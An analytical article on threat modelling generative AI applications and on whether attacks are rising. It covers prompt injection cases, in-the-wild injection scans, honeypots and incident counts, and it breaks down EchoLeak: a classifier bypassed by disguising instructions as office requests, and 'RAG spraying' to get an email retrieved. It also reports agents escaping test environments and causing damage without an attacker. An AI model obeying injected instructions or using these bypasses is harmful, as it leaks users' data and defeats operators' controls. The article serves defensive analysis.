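# Threat modelling generative AI applications: attacks on production AI systems and the weaknesses they use

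## Threat models, production systems and three recurring weaknesses

A generative AI application is a product built around a model that produces text, code or images, together with the data sources, tools, accounts and servers it needs. Common examples are customer-service chatbots, email assistants and coding tools. Threat modelling is the practice of writing down what such a product does, what can go wrong with it, what its makers do about that, and how they check the result. *Threat modeling for generative AI applications*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls the practice essential. According to AWS, attacks on AI systems are becoming more frequent and are moving from controlled settings into production systems, meaning systems in live use. AWS says these attacks target three weaknesses: exposed personal data, a lack of oversight over decisions,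 and insufficient logging and monitoring.

AWS gives no figures for the claim and cites no incident. The guidance is part of AWS's *Navigating the security landscape of generative AI*, a white paper dated 8 April 2025 for chief information security officers. The advice is practical, but AWS also sells some of the controls it suggests, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which limits harmful or biased output. The claim may still be right, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. Collecting that evidence requires some care with terms, because people use "attack on an AI system" for anything from a researcher's trick on a test account to the theft of customers' records.

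### The parts of an application

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) trace risks to every stage of a system's life, from collecting training data to maintenance after release, and to the data, tools and permissions that developers connect to the model. They point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent (a model that can use tools to act) with permission to write to a database.

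Take a shop's assistant and a customer who asks where a parcel is. The application places the developer's standing instructions in front of the question, adds the order record and perhaps a help page, and passes the whole text to the model. The model produces a request to look up the courier's status. A tool carries out that request with a stored credential, the result goes back to the model as more text, and the model writes the reply. The parts are these:

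| Part | What it does | Whose material it carries |
|---|---|---|
| User | Asks questions and gives orders | The user's own, which may be hostile |
| System instructions | Tell the model its task and its limits | The developer's |
| Model | Turns the combined text into an answer or a request to use a tool | Everyone's, in one text |
| Retrieved documents | Supply emails, files, web pages or records | That of whoever wrote them, often an outsider |
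| Tools | Search, send, write, buy or delete | Results from other systems, which may include outsiders' text |
| Stored credentials | Open other systems to the tools; an access token, for instance, lets one program use another on a user's behalf without a password | The user's or the operator's secrets |
| Servers | Run the application; the inference server runs the model and answers requests to it | Whatever the server is processing at that moment |
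| Logs | Record what the system did | Copies of any of the above |

Trusted and untrusted material first mix in the prompt, the combined text that the model reads, which can contain both the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. They mix again when the model uses tools, because a request that originates in an outsider's text can lead to an action taken with the operator's authority.

Many applications connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* explains that MCP leaves each developer to decide how a tool server checks who is calling, how it stores credentials and how much power it has over the database behind it. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities, including missing authentication, in three from widely used projects.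 According to Pillar Security's *Valid but never issued*, the core risk is that an MCP server acts with its own credentials and network access rather than the caller's. If the server fails to check the caller, someone with few permissions can use the server's broader ones.

Document retrieval raises the same problem. *Runtime conventional security threats*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), advises developers to apply the user's own access rights to everything the application fetches, so that a question from one department cannot retrieve another department's files. OWASP also points out that an AI system is an IT system, so an attacker can break into its user database by conventional means, without sending the model any input.

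### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a large language model reads the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and generates text by predicting which token is likely to come next. Developers can mark where their instructions end and a document begins, and they can train the model to give their instructions more weight, but nothing in the way the model processes tokens enforces that separation.

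David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives a harmless example. A recruiter's application instructs a model to judge whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then adds each candidate's CV. One candidate hides an instruction in the CV, where the recruiter won't notice it, to ignore earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the hidden text in the same sequence as the recruiter's instructions, and the candidate may get the interview. This is indirect prompt injection because the instruction is in content that the model reads, and the candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system. If the candidate typed the same words into a chat window on the recruiter's site, the injection would be direct.

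Jailbreaking is a related but narrower term. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use it to mean getting a model to break its safety policies, whereas an attacker who injects a prompt may have other aims, such as misusing a tool or exfiltrating data (sending it to someone not entitled to it).

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, corrected a comparison that security staff often make between prompt injection and SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. In both attacks, a system executes data as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries because a database engine can keep commands and values apart. A language model has no such separation, and David C thinks prompt injection will probably never be eliminated in the same way. Detectors, special training and marked-off data sections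 make an attack less likely to succeed. A filter for known phrases does little, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone without them can induce to act on their behalf. A designer who accepts this assumes that some injections will succeed and limits what the system may do with ordinary code outside the model. He quotes with approval a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, who helped to popularise the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's mail would therefore lose every tool the stranger should not have. The rule is simple, but it would make an email assistant much less useful, because acting on incoming mail is much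 of what people want one for.

### Four questions and two catalogues

Threat modelling is older than generative AI. Adam Shostack, a security engineer who wrote a well-known textbook on the practice, organises it around four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? For an AI application, the team first draws the parts in the table and marks each place where material passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted component. It then asks what an attacker could send through each of these crossings. In response, it adds preventive controls, which stop an attack, or detective controls, which reveal one, and finally tests whether they work.

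AWS recommends that the team first settle the application's level of agency, meaning how much it may decide and do on its own. Starting there makes sense if David C is right about injection, because the worst outcome is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. AWS then covers where the application checks identity and permission, and finally an incident plan that fits the logs the application keeps.

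AWS names two catalogues to work from. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications ranks the main security risks in products built on large language models, with prompt injection first. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the other, MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems.

### The three weaknesses, with a test for each

AWS does not define its three weaknesses, so they would fit almost any failure. Each needs a definition that someone could check against a real product.

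Personal data, or PII, is information that identifies a person, such as a name, an email address or a health record. An application has **exposed personal data** when someone can obtain, in a single step, personal data they have no right to see. The step might be asking the assistant a question, sending an email that the assistant will read, or using one stolen credential. An assessor can test for this weakness by listing the records that each person who could take such a step, including outsiders, would be able to open. If the list includes any record that the person may not see, the application has the weakness, even if nobody has exploited it. Most applications that handle customer records will fail to some degree, so the length of the list is more useful than a pass-or-fail result.

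A threat model also has to cover copies of documents, which many applications store as embeddings, lists of numbers that make the documents searchable by meaning. OWASP does not consider a leak of embeddings minor, though operators often do. It cites research in which attacks recovered about 50–70% of the words from sentence embeddings and reconstructed up to 92% of short texts exactly.

**Weak oversight of decisions.** Human oversight means that a person can see a decision or action, and stop or reverse it, before it does harm. Testing for it means identifying the most damaging action the application's tools allow, who would see it in time, and how they would stop or undo it. Oversight is weak if there is no such person or no such means. A confirmation box fails when it shows the model's own summary of an email instead of the actual recipient and attachment, because the person approving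 it cannot see what will happen. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list human approval among the defences for tool use, alongside least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task needs. The two partly substitute for each other, since an agent that cannot delete records does not need anyone to watch it for deletions.

**Poor logging and monitoring.** Logging records what a system did, while monitoring examines the records in time to respond. An application can have good logs that nobody reads, so both need testing. The operator can test the logs by picking an action the application took last week and trying to find out who prompted it, what the model had read and which tools it used. They can then test the monitoring by asking what would have alerted someone in time to prevent at least some of the damage if that action had been hostile. David C recommends logging enough to spot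 suspicious activity, potentially the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. He adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can give early warning.

Better logging can expose more sensitive data, which is presumably why AWS advises readers to weigh its pros and cons. A full record of prompts contains whatever users typed and whatever the application retrieved for them. Logs can also contain API keys, the secret strings that give a program access to a service. After a break-in at the AI company NEAR AI, two customers learned that logs had exposed their API keys, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026).

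A single incident can involve all three weaknesses. Suppose the shop's assistant also reads incoming email and can send replies. A stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction to look up another customer's order and mail the details to an outside address. The assistant has access to every customer's orders, so the data is exposed. It sends the reply without human review, so oversight is missing. The log records the conversation but not the tool calls, and the shop learns of the leak from the customer. Restricted access or a human check could have prevented the leak, while a better log would only have helped the shop discover it sooner.

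### Demonstration, attempt, compromise, accident

Published accounts of "AI attacks" describe four kinds of event, and they carry different weight as evidence for what AWS claims.

A demonstration is an attack that researchers have shown to work on a real product, with no known victim. It proves that a weakness exists, but not whether anyone else has used it. An attempt is a hostile act against live systems that is not known to have succeeded. A compromise is a successful attack on someone else's live system without permission. An accident is harm that an AI application causes without an attacker, such as when an agent deletes the wrong files. Accidents can reveal the same weaknesses as attacks, particularly in oversight, but they are not evidence that attacks are increasing.

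ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes one compromise and one attempt that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed together in 2026. In March an attacker found a METR application whose login check had silently failed, leaving it open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked the agent inside for the API key to its model provider, got it, and over three weeks used up $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR's monitoring clearly failed. Staff were used to heavy consumption and odd error messages, and their dashboard did not show all users the requests that the provider was rejecting. METR also had no way at the time to cap spending on a key. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information, so the case does not support the part of AWS's claim about personal data.

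In May, METR saw attackers probing its public systems, trying stolen passwords and sending its staff deceptive messages. They also tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake.

### Attacks on AI applications and attacks made with AI

In the May episode, METR's attackers relied heavily on AI agents to search for vulnerabilities. Their use of AI doesn't show whether the target was an AI application. An attack on an AI application exploits the model or something around it, such as the prompt, tools, credentials or servers. An attack made with AI can have any target, so a count that combines the two kinds of attack will rise whenever criminals adopt better tools, even if AI applications are no less safe than before.

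An intruder used AI to breach Chainstack, a company that runs blockchain infrastructure for others. According to the company's account, reported by The Block, the intruder entered a development environment on 26 October 2026, reached parts of the production environment on 29 October, and kept access until Chainstack detected the intrusion and cut it off on 31 October. The intruder got in through a copy of Grafana, a program for displaying system data, which staff had set up for testing and left open to the internet without changing the administrator password. The intruder accessed customers' names, email addresses and password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords), and Chainstack told customers to treat the credentials for their blockchain nodes as exposed.

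Chainstack concluded with high confidence that the intruder used ARTEX, whose name appeared in all the traces left behind. ARTEX is open-source software, released in July 2026, that uses several AI agents to plan and carry out a break-in. It was made for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system to check its defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports Microsoft's judgement that ARTEX automates familiar attack techniques and adds no new ones. Consistent with this, Chainstack found no sign that the intruder had exploited any software flaw. The intruder needed only default passwords, excessive permissions and long-lived credentials.

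According to the Albanian-language news site 24-ore, in *Chainstack zbulon sulm kibernetik me agjentë të inteligjencës artificiale*, the intruder moved from Grafana to an MCP tool server, a kind of component that serves AI agents. The server required no authentication, and its account had administrator rights over the whole cluster of machines. A threat model of the server should have caught both faults. Still, nobody had to mislead a Chainstack model, and the customer data came from an ordinary database. At NEAR AI, the target was an AI application. The attacker exploited a flaw in the software that runs the company's models and, as The Block reported, downloaded the account details of about 100 users.

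## Whether attacks are becoming more frequent

Showing that attacks are becoming more frequent requires at least two counts of the same kind of event, made in the same way at different dates. Google published such a comparison in April 2026. Its security staff searched for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive of the public web that captures 2–3 billion pages every month, mostly static ones such as blogs, forums and comment sections. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, so the search covered very little social media.

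A program first searched for pages with familiar injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then judged what each suspicious text was for and whether it belonged with the rest of the page, and finally people checked the results. Phrase matching alone was unreliable because most of the early matches were research papers, lessons and security articles that quoted the phrases to explain the attack. The method also misses injections with unusual wording.

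Many of the real injections were harmless. Some site owners told AI assistants to change their tone as a prank, or to add useful context to a summary. Others told assistants to recommend their business over its competitors, or to stay off the site. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and several tried to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It found few of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were still experimenting.

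Google ran the search on several snapshots and found 32% more detections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. Because it searched archived pages, it could apply its method to both months, so better detection probably doesn't explain the rise. But Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 detections to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Chance could easily explain the smaller increase but not the larger one, because a count of independent events typically varies by about its square root. Google also doesn't say whether it corrected for the size of each snapshot, or whether a detection is a page, a website or a single instruction.

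### How common injected pages are

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases. That half contained 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They found 27,860 matches and, after checking, accepted 12,075 as real injections. These appeared on 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million pages searched.

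The researchers then added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. In this larger set, one instruction to send users to a particular website appears 1,262 times across 359 pages on a single host. How much this activity adds to a statistic depends on whether injections, pages or sites are counted. If a site owner like this one changed a page template between November and February, Google's figure could change noticeably without any new attacker.

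Most of the injections seem to come from a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their content. Site operators placed 78% of them. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by purpose, and an injection could have more than one. They labelled 8,894 as attempts to disrupt an AI system, nearly all by making it produce garbage. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. Only 13, on ten hosts, were meant to extract confidential data, and nine of those targeted only the system's own instructions.

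Khodayari and colleagues tested whether such text works in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the instruction in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Those rates are low for a summarising task, but an attacker who puts an instruction on a public page does no extra work when another agent reads it. The study covers a single snapshot, so it cannot show a trend.

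### What security companies find

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 on injections found in data from its monitoring systems. It identified 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing an instruction. Some pages shrink the text to zero size, while others split a command across several page elements or assemble it only after the page has loaded.

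The most elaborate of its examples is a scam advertisement. Advertising platforms can use a model to review advertisements and reject fraudulent ones. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a page selling "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments, whose code contained 24 injection attempts meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the page. The page's creators had labelled some of the methods in the code, apparently to try many at once in the hope that one would get through. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported injection of its kind outside a test, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed reviewer.

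Unit 42 describes twelve cases. It grades their severity by what the attacker intended, because it can see little of what succeeded. A hidden comment instructing an AI to delete its database is therefore rated critical even if it is unlikely to work. The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6% of the injections), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Attempts to get past AI content moderation make up 9.5% in the text but 5.5% in the accompanying chart. Unit 42 doesn't publish the total number of injections or the period the percentages cover. Even shares measured consistently over time wouldn't show whether attacks were increasing, since the share of one kind can rise simply because another has become rarer.

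Forcepoint, another security company, published its findings in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that Forcepoint found by searching for four familiar phrases. One page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal and a link for making the payment. Unit 42 also lists this site, so combining the two companies' lists would count it twice.

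Several of the other pages look like jokes. One site contained a hidden request for AI summaries to repeat the word "cows", and another asked for a poem about corn. The injection that Sewani considers the most technically sophisticated is in a comment labelled "AI funnies". The label may be accurate, though Sewani suggests it is a disguise. A page with a request for a secret API key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle. Copying would explain the repeated wording on different sites as well as the organised tooling that Sewani infers from it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections, whatever the purpose.

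Forcepoint names no victim, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, went beyond the evidence in writing that the attack "is now being executed against production AI systems". Forcepoint and Google had reported instructions on web pages but had not shown that any production system obeyed them.

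### Instructions sent to a particular agent

An attacker who puts an injection on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit, but one who sends it by email can choose whose assistant will read it. EchoLeak, an attack that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, also arrived by email. In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda described a criminal version. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that each message carried a malicious attachment, protected by a password, which makes it harder for security software to inspect. The message also contained a hidden instruction that could make the recipient's assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. A recipient who had overlooked the email might then open it.

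The message came from a public-sector domain and had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, which helped it pass reputation-based filters. Barracuda's example matches AWS's claim more closely than most of the web pages do, because the sender was clearly hostile and was targeting tools that people use at work. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or whether any assistant complied, so the example is evidence that this type of attempt occurs, but not of how often.

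Alibaba Cloud's case is harder to classify. In December 2026 a developer found that the company's official command-line tool was returning unusual error messages to his AI agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the messages asked the agent for information that the developer's queries didn't require. They requested the computer's login name and public IP address, the email address attached to the developer's code, and the address of the code repository. They also asked the agent for its task, instructions and available tools.

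Alibaba Cloud said that the messages were a security measure, triggered by a high rate of requests, to separate suspected automated abuse from ordinary use. It promised to stop sending such information as prompts. The developer had tested the explanation by repeating his requests from a separate program, and a single request brought back the prompt if it carried the tool's identifying text. But his checks came from one machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The developer supplied no data, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had supplied any.

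This was an attempted attack if using an error message as cover to ask for a customer's details counts as hostile. Alibaba Cloud would call it a defence, and many website owners would describe their own attempts the same way. For a threat model, the motive matters less than how instructions reach the agent. They can come from a supplier the agent has good reason to contact, through a tool its developer installed on purpose.

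### Decoys that imitate model servers

Attackers also look for the servers that run models. Researchers can observe these attackers with a honeypot, a decoy with no legitimate users. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports on four honeypots built to imitate Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines. Ollama does not require a password by default, so anyone can use it if its owner connects it to the internet without restricting access. The honeypots returned plausible replies but had no model behind them. They ran in a commercial cloud and on a university network for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026.

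The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% were only for information, such as the software version or the list of installed models. Another 56,063 contained input for a model to process, much of it trivial arithmetic, probably to check that a real model was answering. In other requests, the senders tried to read files containing passwords and cloud credentials, install cryptocurrency-mining software, and replace a model's instructions so that it would ask its users for Bitcoin.

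Elzer and colleagues point out that not all traffic to an open server is malicious, since Shodan, Censys and other services routinely scan the internet. The total also depends heavily on a few busy senders. One address made 63,690 requests to a single decoy, or 22% of everything recorded. Location had a large effect. The simpler version of the decoy received 156,169 requests in the cloud and 47,134 on the university network, running the same software over the same 84 days.

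This makes it risky to compare honeypots from different dates. Elzer and colleagues cite another decoy, HIVE-AI, which recorded 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. HIVE-AI ran at one site and imitated five services, so a difference between the two daily rates would be weak evidence that attackers' behaviour had changed. Measuring a trend would require leaving the same decoys in the same places for a year or more. Honeypots also can't measure how often attacks on real servers succeed. Official lists of exploited AI software are better evidence of that.

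### Incident ledgers and surveys

Counts of incidents come closer to measuring harm, but they depend on what companies disclose. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, keeps a public ledger of cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contained 59 incidents by 30 October 2026. They took place between July 2025 and September 2026, about four a month. They range from agents escaping their test environments to attacks through software suppliers, so the total includes both accidents and compromises.

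Separating them would require knowing the causes, which companies fully disclosed in only 24% of the incidents, or about 14. Companies identified the exact model and version in only 12%, or about seven. Manifold found that they omitted or only partly disclosed 92% of the other core details of the agents' setup, including the system prompt and reasoning settings. An outsider can't tell from most of these cases whether better oversight, tighter access or earlier monitoring would have helped.

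The ledger also undercounts incidents from recent months. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. If that delay held, more than half of the incidents that began after 21 August were still undisclosed at the October count. A monthly chart would therefore fall at the end even if incidents were happening at a steady rate. The true delay may be longer, because the median leaves out undisclosed incidents.

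Some trackers have the opposite problem and exaggerate the recent past. PointGuard AI (2026), a security company, announced a list of nearly 80 AI security incidents from 2025 and 2026. It said more than half had occurred in the first 90 days of 2026, but the announcement is dated 18 February, the 49th day of the year. Taken literally, the figures imply that the daily rate had risen more than sevenfold since 2025. A researcher who starts a list in early 2026 could get a similar result even if the rate had not risen, because recent events are easier to find and last year's lists used other definitions. PointGuard AI also includes "demonstrated vulnerabilities", so some of its incidents may have had no victim.

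Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* separates realised harm from what researchers have only shown to be possible. It criticises most public lists for mixing the two, and says that "once mixed the counts mean nothing". That is a little strong, since a mixed list is still useful for finding cases, but the criticism is right about trends, because a busy year for security researchers could double the length of such a list while the number of victims stayed the same.

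The largest total comes from the data security company Cyera. *ai agent security weekly issue 19* (mrdecentralize, 2026) reports that Cyera analysed 7,200 publicly reported AI security and operational incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. In 188 of them, an autonomous agent caused damage with no attacker involved. These numbers deserve caution because they come from a newsletter's summary of a company's analysis, but they illustrate how many accidents a large total can include.

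Security advisories are easier to count because software projects publish them in a standard form. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) gives OWASP's figures for the five agent projects with the most advisories. The workflow platform n8n had 57, Claude Code 22, AutoGPT 15, Dify 13 and Roo-Code 11. An advisory announces a flaw, so these counts don't measure how many attackers used the flaws. A project can also accumulate many advisories because its code is poor, researchers examine it closely or its maintainers are unusually open.

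The 2025 edition of OWASP's report described plausible threats to agents, whereas the 2026 edition cites vendor advisories and breach reports as evidence for nearly every category. One case involved LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. In March 2026, a version with a backdoor was available for three hours and received nearly 47,000 downloads. Counting this as one compromise understates its reach, but counting each download would be worse, since one organisation may download a package many times and a download does not show that an attacker used the backdoor.

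Surveys of organisations can pick up incidents that never became public. HiddenLayer (2026), an AI security company, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders. It found that 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the previous year, and 53% admitted withholding a breach report for fear of a backlash. Both figures suggest that public records miss many incidents. The first also limits the survey, because respondents cannot report breaches they did not notice. HiddenLayer linked one in eight reported AI breaches to agents, but that share would grow as agents became more common, even if each agent was no more dangerous.

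A poll by the software company ServiceNow had a more dramatic result. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports that 88% of firms had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. However, 51% of the firms had between 100 and 999 agents, and 38% had upwards of 1,000. If each agent had a 2% chance of an incident in a year, independently of the others, a firm with ten agents would have an 18% chance of at least one incident, and a firm with a hundred would have an 87% chance. The percentage of firms with an incident could therefore rise steeply as firms add agents, even if the risk of each agent stays the same.

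### The counts side by side

The table sorts the counts by what they measure. Several counts cover more than one kind of event, and the last three rows are based on announcements of flaws or survey answers rather than recorded attacks.

| Source | Method and period | Result | What it measures | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Repeated scan of archived web pages, November 2025 to February 2026 | 32% more malicious detections | Attempts | No absolute numbers; one published comparison |
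| Khodayari and colleagues | Scan of 1.2 billion pages, October 2025 | 12,075 injections on 285 hosts | Attempts, mixed with site owners' defences | One snapshot |
| Unit 42 | Company telemetry, period not given | 22 techniques, 12 described cases | Attempts | No total |
| Sewani, for Forcepoint | Search for known phrases, period not given | 10 injections | Attempts and apparent jokes | Selected examples |
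| Mascellino, on Barracuda | Analysis of phishing emails, October 2026 | One campaign | Attempts | Extent unknown |
| The Hacker News, on Alibaba Cloud | One developer's tests, December 2026 | One service sending prompts | Attempt, if hostile | Another user could not reproduce it |
| Elzer and colleagues | Four decoy servers, 84 days in 2026 | 290,887 requests | Mostly probes, some attempts | Depends on location and a few senders |
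| IT Brew, on Manifold | Public disclosures, July 2025 to September 2026 | 59 incidents | Compromises and accidents | Late and incomplete disclosure |
| PointGuard AI | Published reports, 2025 to February 2026 | Nearly 80 incidents | Incidents mixed with demonstrations | Inconsistent dates |
| mrdecentralize, on Cyera | Public reports, September 2023 to May 2026 | 7,200 incidents, including 188 cases of agent damage without an attacker | Mixed; the 188 are accidents | Second-hand summary |
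| Help Net Security, on OWASP | Advisories for agent projects, report of 2026 | 118 in the five projects with most | Known flaws | Says nothing about use by attackers |
| HiddenLayer | Survey of 250 leaders, published March 2026 | 31% do not know if they had a breach | Reported compromises | Unnoticed breaches |
| ITPro, on ServiceNow | Poll of security leaders, past year | 88% of UK firms had an agent incident | Compromises and accidents | Depends on agents per firm |

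Adding the rows together would be meaningless because they count different things and probably include some of the same cases. Only Google repeats a count of attempts using comparable material, and none of the sources does this for compromises.

### From a count to a rate

AWS's claim can mean that the total number of attacks has risen, or that a given application is more likely to be attacked. The second meaning matters more to someone deciding how to protect a product, and checking it requires knowing how many applications attackers could reach.

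Google found that malicious injections rose by 32%. If the number of exposed applications had risen by 50% over the same period, attempts per application would have fallen by 12% (1.32 ÷ 1.50 = 0.88). If the number of applications had risen by only 10%, attempts per application would have risen by 20%. Google's figure is compatible with both. One injection on a web page can also reach many agents, so if people send more agents to browse the web, each agent may encounter more injections even though nobody has written new ones.

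Calculating an attack rate requires knowing how many systems could be attacked, which is difficult to estimate even for a single product. For exposed Ollama servers, Elzer and colleagues cite nearly 20,000 found through Shodan, and 152,137 that another team observed over 362 days. The larger number is cumulative, so it includes servers that were online only briefly. The attack rate per server could differ more than sevenfold depending on which figure is used. Companies also have trouble counting their own systems. In ServiceNow's poll, only 53% of security teams had a full and accurate record of their agents in production, and 24% had found agents that nobody had registered.

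Detection and reporting affect the top of the fraction, the number of known attacks. A company that installs its first tool for spotting injections will see its count of known attempts jump from zero, even if it had been missing them for years. New disclosure rules would similarly raise the number of known compromises, since 53% of HiddenLayer's respondents had withheld reports. That increase would reflect fuller reporting as much as greater danger. Counts can also be biased downward. If attackers replace familiar phrases with new wording, a scan like Google's will find fewer injections even as attacks become more serious.

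Most of these counts come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they count. The counts may still be accurate, and such companies often have the best view of criminal traffic. Their commercial interest shows mainly in the examples they choose and how they label them. Sewani, for example, treats a request for a poem about corn as a denial-of-service attack. Khodayari and colleagues, who had no security product to promote, found that most in-page injections targeted crawlers and scrapers, and that data theft was rare. Google has mixed interests because it sells both security services and the AI products that attackers would target.

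Two readings are too few to show whether attempts are growing at a constant rate, jumped once or merely fluctuated. If the 32% increase did repeat every three months, attempts would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.04). Google expects attacks to grow in both scale and sophistication. Its better argument for this is that agents are becoming more capable, and so more valuable to attack, while criminals are using AI to lower their own costs. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) offers some support, reporting that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection.

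AWS published its claim in April 2025, seven months before the first of Google's two readings, so a rise over the following winter cannot show what AWS had observed. Half of the claim, that attempts are no longer confined to laboratories, has held up well since then. Hostile instructions now appear on public websites and in phishing emails, and strangers probe any model server they can find. The only evidence that attempts are becoming more frequent is one comparison over three months, and there is no such comparison for successful attacks.

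## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chat history, and only people inside the organisation can use it. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found that an outsider could still get data out of it by sending an employee a single email. They called the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which finished fixing it in May. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account.

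On 11 June 2025, Microsoft published an advisory on the flaw, numbered CVE-2025-32711. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, the advisory describes an "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak on a production system, and nobody has identified a victim. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, though he doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based entirely on public material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first known case of a prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. Their timeline records no exploitation outside the research, although "weaponized" suggests criminal use.

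The basic method was not new either. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Ravia claims more narrowly that EchoLeak avoided the limits of earlier attacks, in which either the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious content or the attacker could steal only certain data.

### The email arrives

EchoLeak is a "zero-click" attack, meaning the victim does not have to click a link or even open the email. However, the attack works only if the victim asks Copilot something that makes it retrieve the attacker's message.

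Microsoft's first defence was a classifier, a program meant to detect and block prompt injections before they reach the model. The researchers got past it by writing the email as though its instructions were for the employee. The email never mentioned Copilot or AI, so it looked like an ordinary request between office workers.

Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. More examples would probably help, but business email is full of real instructions to gather documents, send figures and follow compliance rules. A classifier strict enough to catch every disguised injection would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Standard email security might not help, since the message contained no malware.

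### Copilot retrieves it while answering another question

The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. To answer a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox and files for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Ravia assumes, without being certain, that the search uses embeddings, which represent passages as points and place those with similar meanings close together. A short email would then be a single point, and only a question close to that point would retrieve it.

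The researchers wrote a long email that the search system would split into many passages. Each section had a heading on a common office subject, such as induction for new staff or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions. An employee who asked Copilot about leave could therefore bring the attacker's text into the prompt. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved documents.

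He also describes a subtler method, which the team did not use. Changing a few characters in a passage can greatly change its embedding while leaving the text readable to a language model. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a passage and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than that between "greeting card messages" and "exploring philosophy of science". An attacker could use altered copies to cover more subjects, but would need to know which embedding model Copilot uses.

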